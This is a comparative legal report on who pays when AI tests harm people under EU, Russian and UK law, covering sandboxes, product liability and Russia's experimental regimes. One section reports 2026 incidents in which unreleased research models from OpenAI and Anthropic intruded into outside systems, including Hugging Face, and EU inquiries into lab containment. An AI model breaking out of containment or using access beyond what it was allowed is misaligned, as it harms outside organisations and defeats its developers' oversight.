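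Under the final recitals, taking part in a sandbox, or completing it, does not count as official approval to release the system. A company that is sued later will therefore find it hard to argue that the authority certified its product as safe.

EU law does require financial cover for some other kinds of test. Under the Medical Devices Regulation of 2017, member states must ensure that insurance, a guarantee or a similar arrangement covers people injured by taking part in a clinical investigation. Motor insurance is compulsory throughout the EU, so the van should be insured. But if experimental software wrongly rejects a job applicant, the AI Act does not ensure that the company can pay compensation. Any duty to insure has to come from national law or from the terms the authority sets for the test.

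### How national law fills the gap

The Commission proposed a directive in 2022 that would have made it easier to prove fault in cases involving AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Apart from product liability, which has its own EU directive, the grounds for compensation still differ from country to country.

Spain's financial sandbox has one of the clearer national rules on liability. A 2020 law on the digital transformation of the financial system makes the company running a test liable to participating customers if it breaks the test protocol, fails to disclose a risk or is careless. The company is also liable for harm from technical or human failures during the test. A customer who loses money because experimental investment software malfunctions therefore does not need to prove that the developers were careless. The company must also hold a financial guarantee, such as insurance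 or a bank guarantee, in proportion to the risk.

The Spanish rule, however, protects only the customers who take part in the test. If the software's trades harmed an investor outside the test, that investor would normally have to prove fault under the Spanish Civil Code. Article 57(12) of the AI Act, by contrast, expressly preserves the claims of third parties but does not mention the people who enrolled. Neither rule takes away the claims that the group it leaves out has under ordinary law.

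Germany treats outsiders better if a vehicle injures them. Under its Road Traffic Act, the vehicle's keeper, normally the delivery company, is strictly liable for injuries caused by operating the vehicle. The main exception is force majeure, meaning an extraordinary outside event. If an automated driving function was in use, strict liability covers up to €10 million for deaths and injuries in a single accident, and victims would have to prove fault to recover more. The rule applies to ordinary driving as well as tests, so the cyclist does not need to know that a test was under way.

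Germany has no equally simple rule for software that harms people in other ways. A rejected borrower or job applicant would have to rely on contract, discrimination or data-protection law, or on the general law of fault. A German court can also award compensation if a company breaks a law meant to protect people like the claimant, but it would first have to decide whether the relevant article of the AI Act is such a law.

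These differences could influence where companies test. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) warns that providers might choose less stringent sandboxes, because each country runs and funds its own. EU rules on cross-border claims normally apply the law of the country where the damage occurs, so a company that chooses where to test is usually also choosing which liability law applies.

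The Council of the EU announced on 4 December 2026 that member states had agreed on common principles for sandboxes of all kinds, including supervised exemptions from some legal requirements, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). The principles are a non-binding recommendation and do not replace national liability law.

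### The exemption for research before release

Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on AI systems or models before a company places them on the market or puts them into service. According to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026), the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A developer can try to break its own model in a laboratory without following the Act, but it must meet the conditions in Article 57 or 60 before it tests a high-risk system on real job applicants.

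The exemption removes only duties under the AI Act. A company can still face a claim for compensation, because ordinary liability law applies to laboratories too.

Some common live tests fall under neither regime. ChatGPT was already on the market when OpenAI tested its GPT-4o update, so a similar trial today would probably not qualify for the exemption. Article 60 covers only high-risk systems, and an ordinary chatbot is not usually one. The company would therefore not need the authority's approval or the users' consent under Article 60, even if it tested on millions of people.

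### Does the Act cover an unreleased model that reaches outside systems?

The intrusions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in summer 2026 raised a question that Article 2(8) does not clearly answer. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) notes that, according to OpenAI's technical report, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the attack on Hugging Face.

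Constantin (2026) writes in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers who think the Act does not apply rely on its research exemption. The exemption's wording gives them a good argument, because it covers "any" testing of AI models before release and makes no exception for tests that go wrong.

The exclusion for testing in real-world conditions does not easily defeat this argument. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI *system*, for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to gather data and check that the system complies with the Act. A model's escape from a laboratory exercise does not fit this definition well, because nobody planned a trial outside the laboratory and breaking into Hugging Face was not the model's intended purpose.

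Andrš argues instead that models a company never releases may still fall under the Act, and that companies cannot assume otherwise. The rules on general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable ones, offer some support for this view. Article 55 requires providers of these models to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its release or use. If the exemption covered everything before release, the reference to development would have little effect.

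Recital 97 also implies that some internal uses are covered. Under the recital, the duties for general-purpose models should not apply to a company's own model if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others, and if the use does not affect people's rights. A research model that helps to build a commercial product might count as essential to it, and one that opened files containing personal data could affect people's rights. But recitals only help to interpret a law's articles, and a court would be reluctant to let one override the plain wording of Article 2(8).

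The Commission would have a stronger case if it focused on models that OpenAI and Anthropic had already released. Both companies sell general-purpose models in the EU and owe duties for them. The research exemption would be much harder to invoke if a released model was involved in an incident. For a model that existed only inside the laboratory, the exemption currently looks like the better argument, although no court has ruled on it.

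Even if the Act applies, the Commission may have trouble fining OpenAI for the original incident because of when it happened. The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine their providers until 2 August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face in July. OpenAI could argue that a fine for its conduct in July would be retroactive. The Commission might reply that OpenAI's safeguards were still inadequate after 2 August, but it would need evidence of that.

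### The Commission's inquiries

The Commission began by asking for documents. According to Constantin, both companies supplied some voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported the inquiry on 14 October. The same day, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said in a speech that the AI Office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used. She did not name the companies. The security questions included whether developers run models in environments the models cannot break out of.

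According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. Officials also wanted to know whether the intrusions had affected any EU-based organisations. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, despite the exemption. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

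The AI Office has few staff for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 people just before the enforcement powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

The Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model for giving incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request. Its fining powers began before autumn 2026, so a fine for any such reply that autumn would avoid the problem of timing. The companies could still dispute whether the Act let the Commission ask about unreleased models. Cruise's penalties in the United States also arose from what it told the authorities.

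A fine can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw a model. These measures do not compensate the organisations whose systems the agents entered. The Commission's fines go to the EU budget, and the Act does not reserve any share for victims.

A victim can complain to a national market surveillance authority under Article 85 of the Act, but the authority cannot award damages. To recover the cost of an intrusion, a company in the EU would have to sue the developer under national law. A Commission decision against the developer could help by establishing what went wrong, but the AI Act does not oblige a national court to follow it.

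## Does EU product liability law cover a system still being tested?

The AI Act leaves compensation to other laws. The EU's Product Liability Directive would be the most useful of these to an injured person, because it does not require proof of carelessness. The Directive almost certainly covers a beta version that a company sells to users, and probably covers a trial that a company runs on public streets as part of its business. It probably does not cover a prototype on a closed track. No court has ruled on these situations under the new Directive, which applies from 9 December 2026.

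### What the new Directive covers

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces a 1985 directive that left unclear whether software was a product. The new directive counts software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A researcher who publishes an experimental model for free is therefore not liable under the Directive, but a company that builds the model into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

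As first published, the Directive covered only products that reached the market or entered service "after 9 December 2026". The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) extended this to include products that did so on 9 December itself. The 1985 rules still govern earlier products.

Any injured individual can claim, so the cyclist hit by the delivery company's van does not need a contract with anyone. Companies cannot claim, so the Directive would not have helped Hugging Face. It also does not cover purely financial loss, which rules out most complaints about an experimental credit model.

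The cyclist can sue the manufacturer of the van and the manufacturer of a defective component, such as the driving software. If both are liable, each owes the full amount. When a manufacturer is based outside the EU, the importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative are liable too. The delivery company is not liable under the Directive merely for operating the van, but it would be liable if it had developed the system itself.

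Many test vehicles are ordinary cars with an experimental system added, like the Volvo that Uber tested in Arizona. If the carmaker authorised the addition, the company that developed the system is liable as the manufacturer of a component. If the carmaker did not authorise it and the change was substantial, the company that made the change is liable as the manufacturer of the modified car.

### Which countries have adopted it

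A directive takes effect through national laws, which had to be in place by 9 December 2026. Only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by August, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve others had drafts, and Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands were on course to adopt theirs in the autumn. Seven more, including France and Ireland, had taken only first steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had shown no public progress.

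If a country is late in transposing the Directive into national law, an injured person normally cannot enforce it directly against a private company. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can, and the victim may have a claim against the state for the delay. The delay matters less to the cyclist than to someone harmed by software alone, because a van was already a product under the 1985 rules.

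### Whether a test counts as first supply or first use

Under Article 11(1)(a), a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Placing on the market means supplying the product in the EU for the first time, for distribution, consumption or use. Putting into service means the "first use of a product in the Union" if it has not already been placed on the market. Either counts only if it happens in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not the company charges for the product. The manufacturer has the burden of proof, so the cyclist does not have to find out how far the van's development had got.

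A company sued over a public test would probably cite Article 3(57) of the AI Act, which says that a real-world test meeting the Act's conditions does not count as placing the system on the market or putting it into service.

This exclusion should not bind a court applying the Directive. It applies only "within the meaning of this Regulation", which is the AI Act, as the European Commission's *Article 3* shows. Article 2(9) of the Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also leaves other EU rules on consumer protection and product safety unchanged.

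The two laws also define "putting into service" differently. The AI Act requires that the system be supplied for its intended purpose, either to a deployer or for the company's own use, while the Directive requires only a first use in a commercial activity. The Directive also counts a company that develops a product for its own use as a manufacturer, which would make little sense if liability always depended on handing the product to someone else.

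The AI Act's liability clauses support the same conclusion because they refer to "Union" as well as national law. If the Directive could never apply to a properly run test, the reference to Union law would cover much less, although it would still cover the right to compensation in data-protection law.

The company has reasonable counterarguments. According to recital 50 of the Directive, a product is normally placed on the market or put into service when it leaves the manufacturer's control, and a test van has not left it. The European Union also aligned the Directive's definitions with its product-safety laws. Under the Commission's handbook on those laws, the Blue Guide, handing over a pre-production unit for testing is not placing it on the market. The guide is not legally binding but is key to interpreting the rules, according to ICAEW's *Updates to EU Blue Guide* (2022). Similarly, under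 guidance from EDANA, a trade association for the nonwoven fabrics industry, a product counts as placed on the market only after its manufacturing stage is finished. But the Blue Guide passage and EDANA's guidance concern placing on the market, and a manufacturer must also show that it did not put the product into service.

Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice on the phrase "put into circulation" in the 1985 directive suggest different answers. In *Veedfald* (2001), a Danish hospital ruined a donated kidney by flushing it with a defective fluid that another hospital had made. The court held that using the fluid in treatment put it into circulation, even though it had never left the control of the public authority that ran both hospitals. In *O'Byrne* (2006), a case about a vaccine, the court held that a product enters circulation when it leaves the production process and enters a marketing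 process in the form the company offers to the public, which would exclude a prototype.

*Veedfald* seems a better guide to a public trial than *O'Byrne*. In *Veedfald*, as in a public trial, the owner used its own product to provide a service, whereas the court in *O'Byrne* was deciding when a time limit started to run. The new Directive's phrase "first use" also contains no reference to marketing.

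### A closed track, a free trial and a paid beta

If the van hits a visitor on a closed track, the Directive probably doesn't cover the accident, because a court would probably require some use beyond development before treating the van as in service. Read literally, the Directive might cover it, since a company that develops vans for profit is using one in the course of its business. But almost any prototype would then be in service as soon as an engineer switched it on, and the defence in Article 11(1)(a) would protect hardly anyone.

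The answer is less clear if the company gives prototypes to its staff for their daily work. Cooley's *The new blue* (2022) points out that one example in the Blue Guide suggests a manufacturer places a product on the market by supplying it to its own employees. This appears to conflict with older guidance that the Commission kept in the same document.

If the van hits the cyclist during a three-month trial delivering residents' parcels for free, the lack of a charge does not help the company, because the Directive's recitals count products supplied in a sponsorship campaign as commercial. The van is doing the job it was built for, for people outside the company, so this looks like a first use. The recitals also count products made for publicly funded services as commercial, so a city's pilot shuttle could qualify. The answer is less certain if the van drives around empty to collect data.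 A university's purely scientific trial may not be commercial at all.

The cyclist's claim is stronger if one company developed the software and another runs the trial. In that case, the developer has supplied a product to another business for use, which fits the definition of placing on the market. The developer could argue that it only handed over a pre-production unit for testing.

A beta release to paying users is the easiest of the three to classify, because the company has supplied software for use and charged for it. Calling it a beta does not change that. A court would consider the label when deciding how much safety people could expect, but a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. The company also cannot exclude its liability in the terms of use. Nor could it do so through a waiver that passengers signed before a public trial, if the trial comes under the Directive.

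### Defects that arise through updates or learning

A manufacturer is normally not liable for a defect that arose after release. The European Union removed this defence for defects that come from software, an update, a missing safety update or a substantial modification, if these are within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer that can send updates still has control.

Companies often test consumer software by trying out a new version of a product people already use, as OpenAI did with its GPT-4o update. If a similar trial in the EU caused a user a medically recognised psychological illness, the company could not defend itself by arguing that the product was safe when it first went on sale. It would also struggle to argue that the product had never reached the market. The user would still have to prove that the update was defective and caused the illness.

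A substantial update can also bring an older product under the new Directive, because the updated product counts as new from the moment of the change. The same principle applies to AI systems that keep learning. Product-safety law sometimes sets the threshold for a substantial change. Where it does not, the change must affect the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and alter or increase the danger. Testing a major update on a small group of users could therefore bring a 2025 chatbot under the 2026 rules for those users.

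A system that learns during a trial may behave in ways its developers never saw. Courts must consider the effect of a product's ability to learn when they decide whether it is defective. Under Recital 32, a manufacturer should remain liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour and that behaviour causes harm.

### The development-risk defence

The Directive keeps the development-risk defence, but the manufacturer has to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, so a small developer cannot rely on its own lack of expertise.

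The test record will often defeat this defence, even though the defence may seem well suited to experiments. If the van had twice failed to recognise a cyclist at dusk on the closed track, the logs would show that the defect was discoverable, and the company could not use the defence for a later accident with the same cause. Logs of long and suitable testing with no sign of the defect would help the company, but they would not be conclusive, because a better method available elsewhere might have found it. A company that skipped the obvious tests would struggle to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect.

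The 1985 directive looked at the state of knowledge when the product entered circulation, while the new Directive also refers to the time the product remains within the manufacturer's control. Suppose two vans enter service in January, and one hits a cyclist in March because of a previously undiscoverable fault. If the second hits someone for the same reason in April, the defence should fail, because the company knew about the fault by then. The company could argue that it can choose the earlier date because the Directive joins the two periods with "or". However, Recital 52 refers only to the period of control, which weakens that argument.

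The developer of a complex AI model may argue that nobody could have predicted a particular mistake. Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered a similar argument in a 2009 case about airbags. It held that the defence applies only if the general risk in the design was undiscoverable, so it is not enough that nobody could have discovered the specific fault that caused the injury. Developers know that their models sometimes make unexpected errors, so the defence would rarely succeed in a court that followed this approach.

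Member states may exclude the defence. Finland will continue to do so, according to Reed Smith, while Hungary restricts it for medicines and Germany denies it only for genetically engineered products. Luxembourg also excluded it under the 1985 rules. To keep an existing exclusion, a government had to notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. A government can also introduce a new exclusion for a specific category of products, which could be automated vehicles, if the exclusion is proportionate and serves the public interest. It must then wait up to six months for the Commission's opinion.

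### What remains when the Directive does not apply

If the manufacturer proves that it never supplied the van or put it into service, the cyclist loses only the claim under the Directive. The cyclist can still bring claims under national law on other grounds, such as carelessness or breach of contract. In Germany, the cyclist could also bring a strict liability claim against the vehicle's keeper. Someone hurt by a system other than a vehicle would usually have to prove fault, and the Directive's rules that help claimants with evidence would not apply.

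The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have provided some of that help. It covered non-contractual claims against both providers and users of AI, according to Verfassungsblog (2025). The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* explains that courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems suspected of causing damage, and that the proposal included a rebuttable "presumption of causality". This presumption would have linked a company's fault to what its system did. If a company had carelessly trained a recruitment tool on biased data, a rejected applicant would still have had to prove the carelessness and the resulting loss. But the court could have presumed that the poor training led to the rejection, unless the company disproved it.

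The proposal would have been less useful during a test than after release. For high-risk systems, the presumption against a provider depended on a breach of certain AI Act duties, such as those on data quality and human oversight, and most of these begin only at release. An applicant rejected during a trial might therefore have had no breach to cite. Access to the company's records could have helped more, if courts had accepted that a company is a provider before it releases anything.

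The Commission listed its proposed AI liability rules for withdrawal on 11 February 2025 because there was no agreement on a final text, according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*. Members of the European Parliament were divided, Euronews (2025) reported, and opponents of the proposal thought that product liability and national law were enough. That argument is weakest for tests, because a manufacturer may be able to show that product liability does not apply. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the Parliament, now wants a liability act that covers testing and development, according to Stanciuc's (2026) *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

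## Who pays under Russia's experimental legal regimes?

A company that tests AI in Russia under an experimental legal regime must compensate the people it harms, even if it followed every rule of the test. Since January 2025, it has also had to carry liability insurance. An experimental legal regime is Russia's form of sandbox, in which a government act replaces specific legal rules for named participants for a set period. Russia's Civil Code determines who must pay, and it gives victims of vehicle accidents a much stronger claim than people harmed by software alone.

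### How a company gets permission

Federal Law 258-FZ, *Об экспериментальных правовых режимах в сфере цифровых инноваций в Российской Федерации* (2020), created the regimes. It covers eight fields, including medicine, transport, farming and finance, and the government can add more. Companies and sole traders can propose a regime, and public bodies can propose one for government services. The proposal must describe the special rules the applicant wants, assess the risk to people and property, and set out measures to reduce it. The applicant must also show that existing rules make the innovation impossible or much harder to introduce. Foreign companies cannot apply. The law at first also excluded applicants whose managers had a criminal record, but the 2024 amendments dropped that condition, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Passed Bill establishing Digital Innovation and AI in Experimental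 Legal Regimes*.

The federal government approves a regime by adopting a programme that sets out its conditions. The Bank of Russia does this for financial services. A regime can last up to three years. The 2024 amendments allow an extension of up to three years with changed conditions, according to an official summary, *Предусмотрено страхование рисков при реализации экспериментального правового режима*.

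A programme can set aside a provision of federal law only if that law expressly permits it. Parliament therefore passed a companion law in 2021 to amend other statutes, including the one on road safety. This made it possible to test driverless taxis, heavy cargo drones and remote medical care (Neznamov, Chache and Churilova, 2025, *What is "Regulatory Path" for Russia?*).

Law 258-FZ also bars programmes from restricting constitutional rights or changing the rules for activities that carry a high risk to the vital interests of people, society or the state. The government evidently thinks these limits allow automated vehicles on public roads, because it approved three programmes for them in 2022. *Shaping Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Model* (Buryaga, Djuzhoma and Artemenko, 2025) reports that 13 of the 16 regimes under way in 2025 concerned unmanned vehicles, including vehicles on the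 M-11 motorway between Moscow and St Petersburg. The rules on vehicle accidents therefore matter most in practice.

Moscow had a separate AI experiment under another 2020 federal law, which let companies on a city register develop AI with anonymised personal data. Its original five-year term began on 1 July 2020 and ended in mid-2025, and only another federal law could have extended it.

### The duty to pay for lawful harm

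Article 5(4) of Law 258-FZ requires whoever causes harm during a regime to compensate the victim, even if the company running the test acted lawfully. It covers harm to a person's life, health or property and to a company's property. The victim need not have enrolled in the test, so the cyclist hit by the delivery company's van can rely on the article.

Without this provision, the delivery company might have argued that it owed the cyclist nothing because the programme allowed it to run the van without a driver. The Civil Code requires compensation for harm caused by lawful actions only where a statute provides for it, as Article 5(4) does.

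The article seems more likely to let a company defend itself by proving that it was not at fault than to impose strict liability for every test, though a court could read it either way. It refers to "civil legislation", and the Civil Code's general rule allows that defence. On this reading, taking part in the programme would not excuse the company, but showing that it had taken proper care could. *Страхование гражданской ответственности за причинение вреда при внедрении искусственного интеллекта* (Баттахов and Овчинникова, 2024) also treats these claims as falling under the Code's general provisions.

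Even then, the victim is better off than under ordinary fault liability in many other countries, because Russian law presumes fault. Someone harmed by an experimental diagnostic system would have to prove the injury and the causal link, but the defendant would have to prove it had been careful.

### Vehicles, robots and software under the Civil Code

The cyclist can claim compensation without proving that anyone was at fault. Article 1079 of the Civil Code imposes strict liability for activities that create an increased danger to other people, such as using vehicles, machinery or high-voltage electricity. Whoever lawfully possesses the dangerous object, such as its owner or leaseholder, must pay. The main defences are force majeure and proof that the victim intended the harm. A court can reduce the award if the victim was grossly careless.

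The delivery company would therefore owe the cyclist compensation even if its safety operator was attentive and the fault lay in another firm's software. The company could then try to recover the money from the developer.

Article 1079 lists only some dangerous activities. In 2010 Russia's Supreme Court told judges that an activity qualifies if it makes harm more likely because people cannot fully control it. A cargo drone would probably meet this test. A pavement delivery robot is a harder case. It is slow and light, but it moves among pedestrians with nobody beside it. A court could also simply treat the robot as a vehicle.

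For a credit model or a chatbot, a court would have to extend a rule written for physical dangers to software, which seems unlikely. Otherwise, the victim would have to rely on the presumption of fault, and would first have to work out whether the developer or the company using the software had caused the harm. Some of these victims may have no claim, such as a rejected loan applicant, who has lost an opportunity rather than existing property.

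The Civil Code also makes manufacturers and sellers strictly liable for defective goods, but only if the buyer acquired them for consumer use. This rule would not help the cyclist sue the maker of a van that the delivery company had bought for its business.

The transport ministry has drafted a law under which the owner of a driverless vehicle would still be the first to pay. According to Российская газета's *В Минтрансе рассказали, кто будет виноват при ДТП с беспилотным автомобилем* (2026), the ministry wants to spare victims complicated technical disputes. The draft also assigns responsibility for the underlying mistake. The developer and manufacturer would answer for design or software defects and for traffic violations by the driving system. The owner or operator would answer for missing a compulsory update, breaking the operating rules or using the vehicle in conditions it was not designed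 for.

РИА Новости's *Минтранс рассказал, кто будет виноват в ДТП с беспилотным автомобилем* (2026) reported that in November the ministry again named the owner, manufacturer and developer as possible defendants, depending on the circumstances. This is consistent with the June proposal if the owner pays the victim first and then recovers the money from whoever was at fault. The compensation rules are still being prepared, according to Autonews' *Страховщики объяснили, кто будет платить за ДТП с беспилотным автомобилем*, so the Civil Code applies for now.

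### Compulsory insurance and the wider circle of people responsible

Parliament amended Law 258-FZ in July 2024 through Law 169-FZ, which took effect on 5 January 2025. Before then, each programme could choose whether to require liability insurance. Every programme must now contain insurance provisions for the companies and sole traders taking part. The insurance has to cover harm to other people's life, health or property, including harm from AI.

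The amendments also made more people responsible for harm, according to *AI News Digest* (2024), a summary by the law firm Zuykov and Partners. The original liability and insurance clause referred to the "subject" of a regime, meaning the company or public body that runs the test. The summaries of the amendments refer to "participants", which also includes anyone who deals with that company within the regime. This suggests that a logistics firm that used the delivery company's vans during the test could have to insure itself too.

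Law 169-FZ also provides for records of the AI technologies in use and access to information about the people responsible for them. This should help a victim who knows which company owned a machine but not who supplied its software. However, being listed in the records does not prove that someone caused the accident.

Law 258-FZ sets no general minimum for the insurance, and each programme sets its own terms, including the insured sum. Баттахов and Овчинникова criticise this and argue that legislation should fix the sums, the events that trigger payment and the procedure for paying. They have a good case, because participants cannot opt out of the insurance and victims have no say in a programme's terms. The Civil Code also provides for legislation to set minimum sums for compulsory insurance.

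They also object that the law does not define precisely who is liable for harm from AI. This matters for insurance because a policy might cover the wrong person. Чугунов (2025), in *Страхование рисков применения технологий искусственного интеллекта*, describes how responsibility might fall on the developer for flaws in the algorithm or its training, on the integrator for installing it wrongly, and on the user for failing to supervise it. If a hospital insured only itself and a court held the developer liable, the hospital's policy would pay nothing. A policy can also cover the developer, but only expressly.

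The problem is smaller for vehicles because Article 1079 requires the owner to pay. Russia also requires ordinary motor insurance, except for vehicles that cannot exceed 20 kilometres per hour. Many delivery robots are probably exempt, so their victims depend on insurance that a programme requires or the company chooses to buy.

Yandex, the Russian technology company that operates many of these robots, says it has a policy of up to 500,000 roubles for each one (Бабкин, 2026, *«Яндекс» прокомментировал ситуацию с роботом, уехавшим с места ДТП*). Other operators may have more or less cover. Yandex's policy would cover most damage to a parked car but might fall well short of the cost of a permanent disability. The company would owe the rest, because the Civil Code requires an insured defendant to pay the difference between the insurance payment and the actual loss.

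### How the harm commission works

If an AI system harms someone's life, health or property during a regime, the 2024 amendments also require the regulator to set up a commission to establish what happened. The regulator is the federal ministry that makes policy for the field, or the Bank of Russia for financial services. A collision with a driverless van would normally go to the transport ministry.

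The commission includes representatives of the regulator and may include other interested parties, such as experts and representatives of business organisations. *AI News Digest* does not list victims or their lawyers among the possible members. The commission could therefore be one-sided, since the regulator may have helped to design the regime and the business members may sympathise with the company.

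The commission examines the nature, extent and circumstances of the harm. It looks for technical failures and mistakes in developing or introducing the AI system. It must also give an opinion on whether anyone needs to take measures to prevent similar harm. In the van's case, it might find that the software failed to recognise cyclists at dusk and recommend that the company test only in daylight until it fixed the problem.

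The commission then records its findings in a written conclusion. The officials who oversee the regimes can, but do not have to, use this conclusion as grounds for suspending the company's status as the subject of a regime, according to Garant's *Procedure for the work of the commission for reviewing cases of harm* (2025). A suspended company would presumably lose the special rules and have to stop any testing that ordinary law forbids.

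Garant reports that officials have approved rules for forming the commission, considering cases and drafting the conclusion, but it mentions no deadlines. A slow inquiry would not take away an injured person's right to sue, because the Civil Code sets no limitation period for claims over injury or death, but it could delay the case if the victim needed the commission's evidence. Claims for damaged property normally expire after three years, so a property owner could not wait indefinitely.

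The conclusion should not bind a court. Under Russia's Code of Civil Procedure, no piece of evidence has a predetermined weight, and the judge would consider the conclusion alongside expert reports, witness statements and the vehicle's recordings. It could still strongly influence the judge, because few victims can afford to have an engineer investigate complex software. A conclusion that the software had an error would make it hard for the company to rebut the presumption of fault. The cyclist could still claim against the van's owner if the conclusion was that the software had no error, because liability under Article 1079 does not depend on a defect.

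The commission's task is to establish facts and recommend precautions, so the victim still has to seek compensation from the company or its insurer, or go to court.

### Accidents reported so far

Most of the recent accidents reported in the Russian press involve delivery robots. According to *В Москве робот-доставщик впервые скрылся с места ДТП* (Бабкин, 2026), the first in Moscow happened in August 2024, when a car clipped a robot crossing Zubovsky Boulevard on a green light. In July 2026 a robot in the north of the city drove into a parked car, turned round and continued along the pavement. Yandex said it would investigate and take any necessary measures.

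Delivery robots began working in Nizhny Novgorod, a large city east of Moscow, in May 2026 and had their first accidents within weeks (НИА Нижний Новгород, *Нижегородцам объяснили, кто отвечает за ДТП с участием роботов-доставщиков*, 2026). In the most serious report, in August, social media posts said that a robot had knocked down a cyclist, who went to hospital. Yandex replied that, according to its sensor data, the robot had been moving at minimal speed and had stopped several metres away (Стройнова, *«Яндекс» прокомментировал ДТП с роботом-курьером в Нижнем Новгороде*, 2026). The company said it had contacted the cyclist and offered support.

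Even under strict liability, the cyclist would have to prove that the robot caused the injury, and the company holds the sensor data. If the robot never touched the bicycle, the cyclist might argue that the robot moved into the way and forced a swerve. A commission could examine the data independently, but the regulator would have to convene one only if the robot was operating under an experimental legal regime.

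No commission case appears in press coverage of delivery robots or driverless cars. This is weak evidence that there has been none, because a commission could finish its work without attracting attention, and the national press might not report drone accidents or unpublished settlements. The government must now send parliament an annual report on the regimes, which would be a natural place to disclose any cases.

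### Why the 2026 AI law leaves liability out

Russia considered a general rule on liability for AI in 2026 and then dropped it. On 18 March the authorities published a draft law on the principles of regulating AI, according to a law firm's briefing, *Закон об ИИ в России*. It would have made everyone involved in an AI system liable for harm in proportion to their fault. According to mv.legal's *Russia Unveils New AI Bill*, developers, operators and service owners would have been liable if they knew, or should have known, that the system could cause harm, unless they proved that they had taken "exhaustive measures" to prevent it.

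Legal experts on the Presidential Council for the Codification and Enhancement of Civil Legislation, which reviews changes to private law, argued that some of the draft's provisions contradicted the Civil Code and undermined the foundations of copyright, according to Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Denuo describes the objection only in general terms, but the liability clause would have conflicted with the Code in at least two ways.

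One conflict is over strict liability. Under Article 1079, the cyclist does not have to show that the van's owner was at fault, but the draft would have made fault the basis of every claim over AI. Automating the van could therefore have weakened the cyclist's claim, because a company with a dangerous machine might have avoided paying by showing that it had done everything possible to prevent accidents.

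The other concerns harm with several causes. Under the Civil Code, people who jointly cause harm are normally each liable to the victim for the full amount. Suppose a court found the developer 70% at fault and the delivery company 30%, and the developer was bankrupt. The cyclist could recover everything from the delivery company under the Code but might have received only 30% under the draft.

The draft had some advantages for people harmed by software. It would have named developers as possible defendants, which the Civil Code does not do, and "exhaustive measures" sounds like a demanding standard. Parliament could have kept these advantages by adding the new claim to the existing ones, but it removed the liability provisions.

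The State Duma, the lower house, adopted the revised law on 8 July, and the upper house approved it on 17 July. President Vladimir Putin had signed it by 26 July, according to *Путин подписал закон, закладывающий правовую основу для развития ИИ в России* (Кузнецов, 2026). Most of the law took effect on 1 September 2026, and the rest will follow on 1 March 2027.

The law covers only large foundation models, meaning general-purpose models with at least a billion parameters (the numbers set during training). It does not cover narrower systems, such as the computer vision in many test vehicles. Its main purpose is to support Russian developers, and it gives benefits to models that qualify as "sovereign" or "national". Developers of these models must take security measures, set operating rules and document the model's limitations. A victim might cite a breach of these duties as evidence of carelessness,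 but would have to sue under the Civil Code.

According to Neznamov and colleagues, Russia's national AI strategy, as revised in February 2024, called for rules defining the limits of developers' responsibility for large generative models. The 2026 law contains no such rules. If such a model harms someone during a test, a Russian court will have to decide under the general law whether the developer, the business that deployed the model or both must pay.

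## Who pays when a test goes wrong in the United Kingdom?

The UK has no general law on testing AI. Regulators supervise tests sector by sector, and people harmed by a test claim under the ordinary law, which usually means proving that a company was careless. If a self-driving vehicle harms someone, however, its insurer has to compensate them whether or not anyone was careless. This rule covers only vehicles that the government has formally recognised as self-driving, so it does not help someone hurt in an ordinary trial.

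### The AI Growth Lab

In October 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) asked for views on an AI Growth Lab, a sandbox for the whole economy. Most UK sandboxes only give companies advice, but this one could change or switch off rules that prevented a test. Under DSIT's plan (*AI Growth Lab*, 2025), legislation would specify which rules ministers could modify. Ministers could then create a separate sandbox for each type of innovation, such as autonomous robots in factories. Each company would receive a licence with its own safeguards and restrictions, and the lab could end a pilot at any time.

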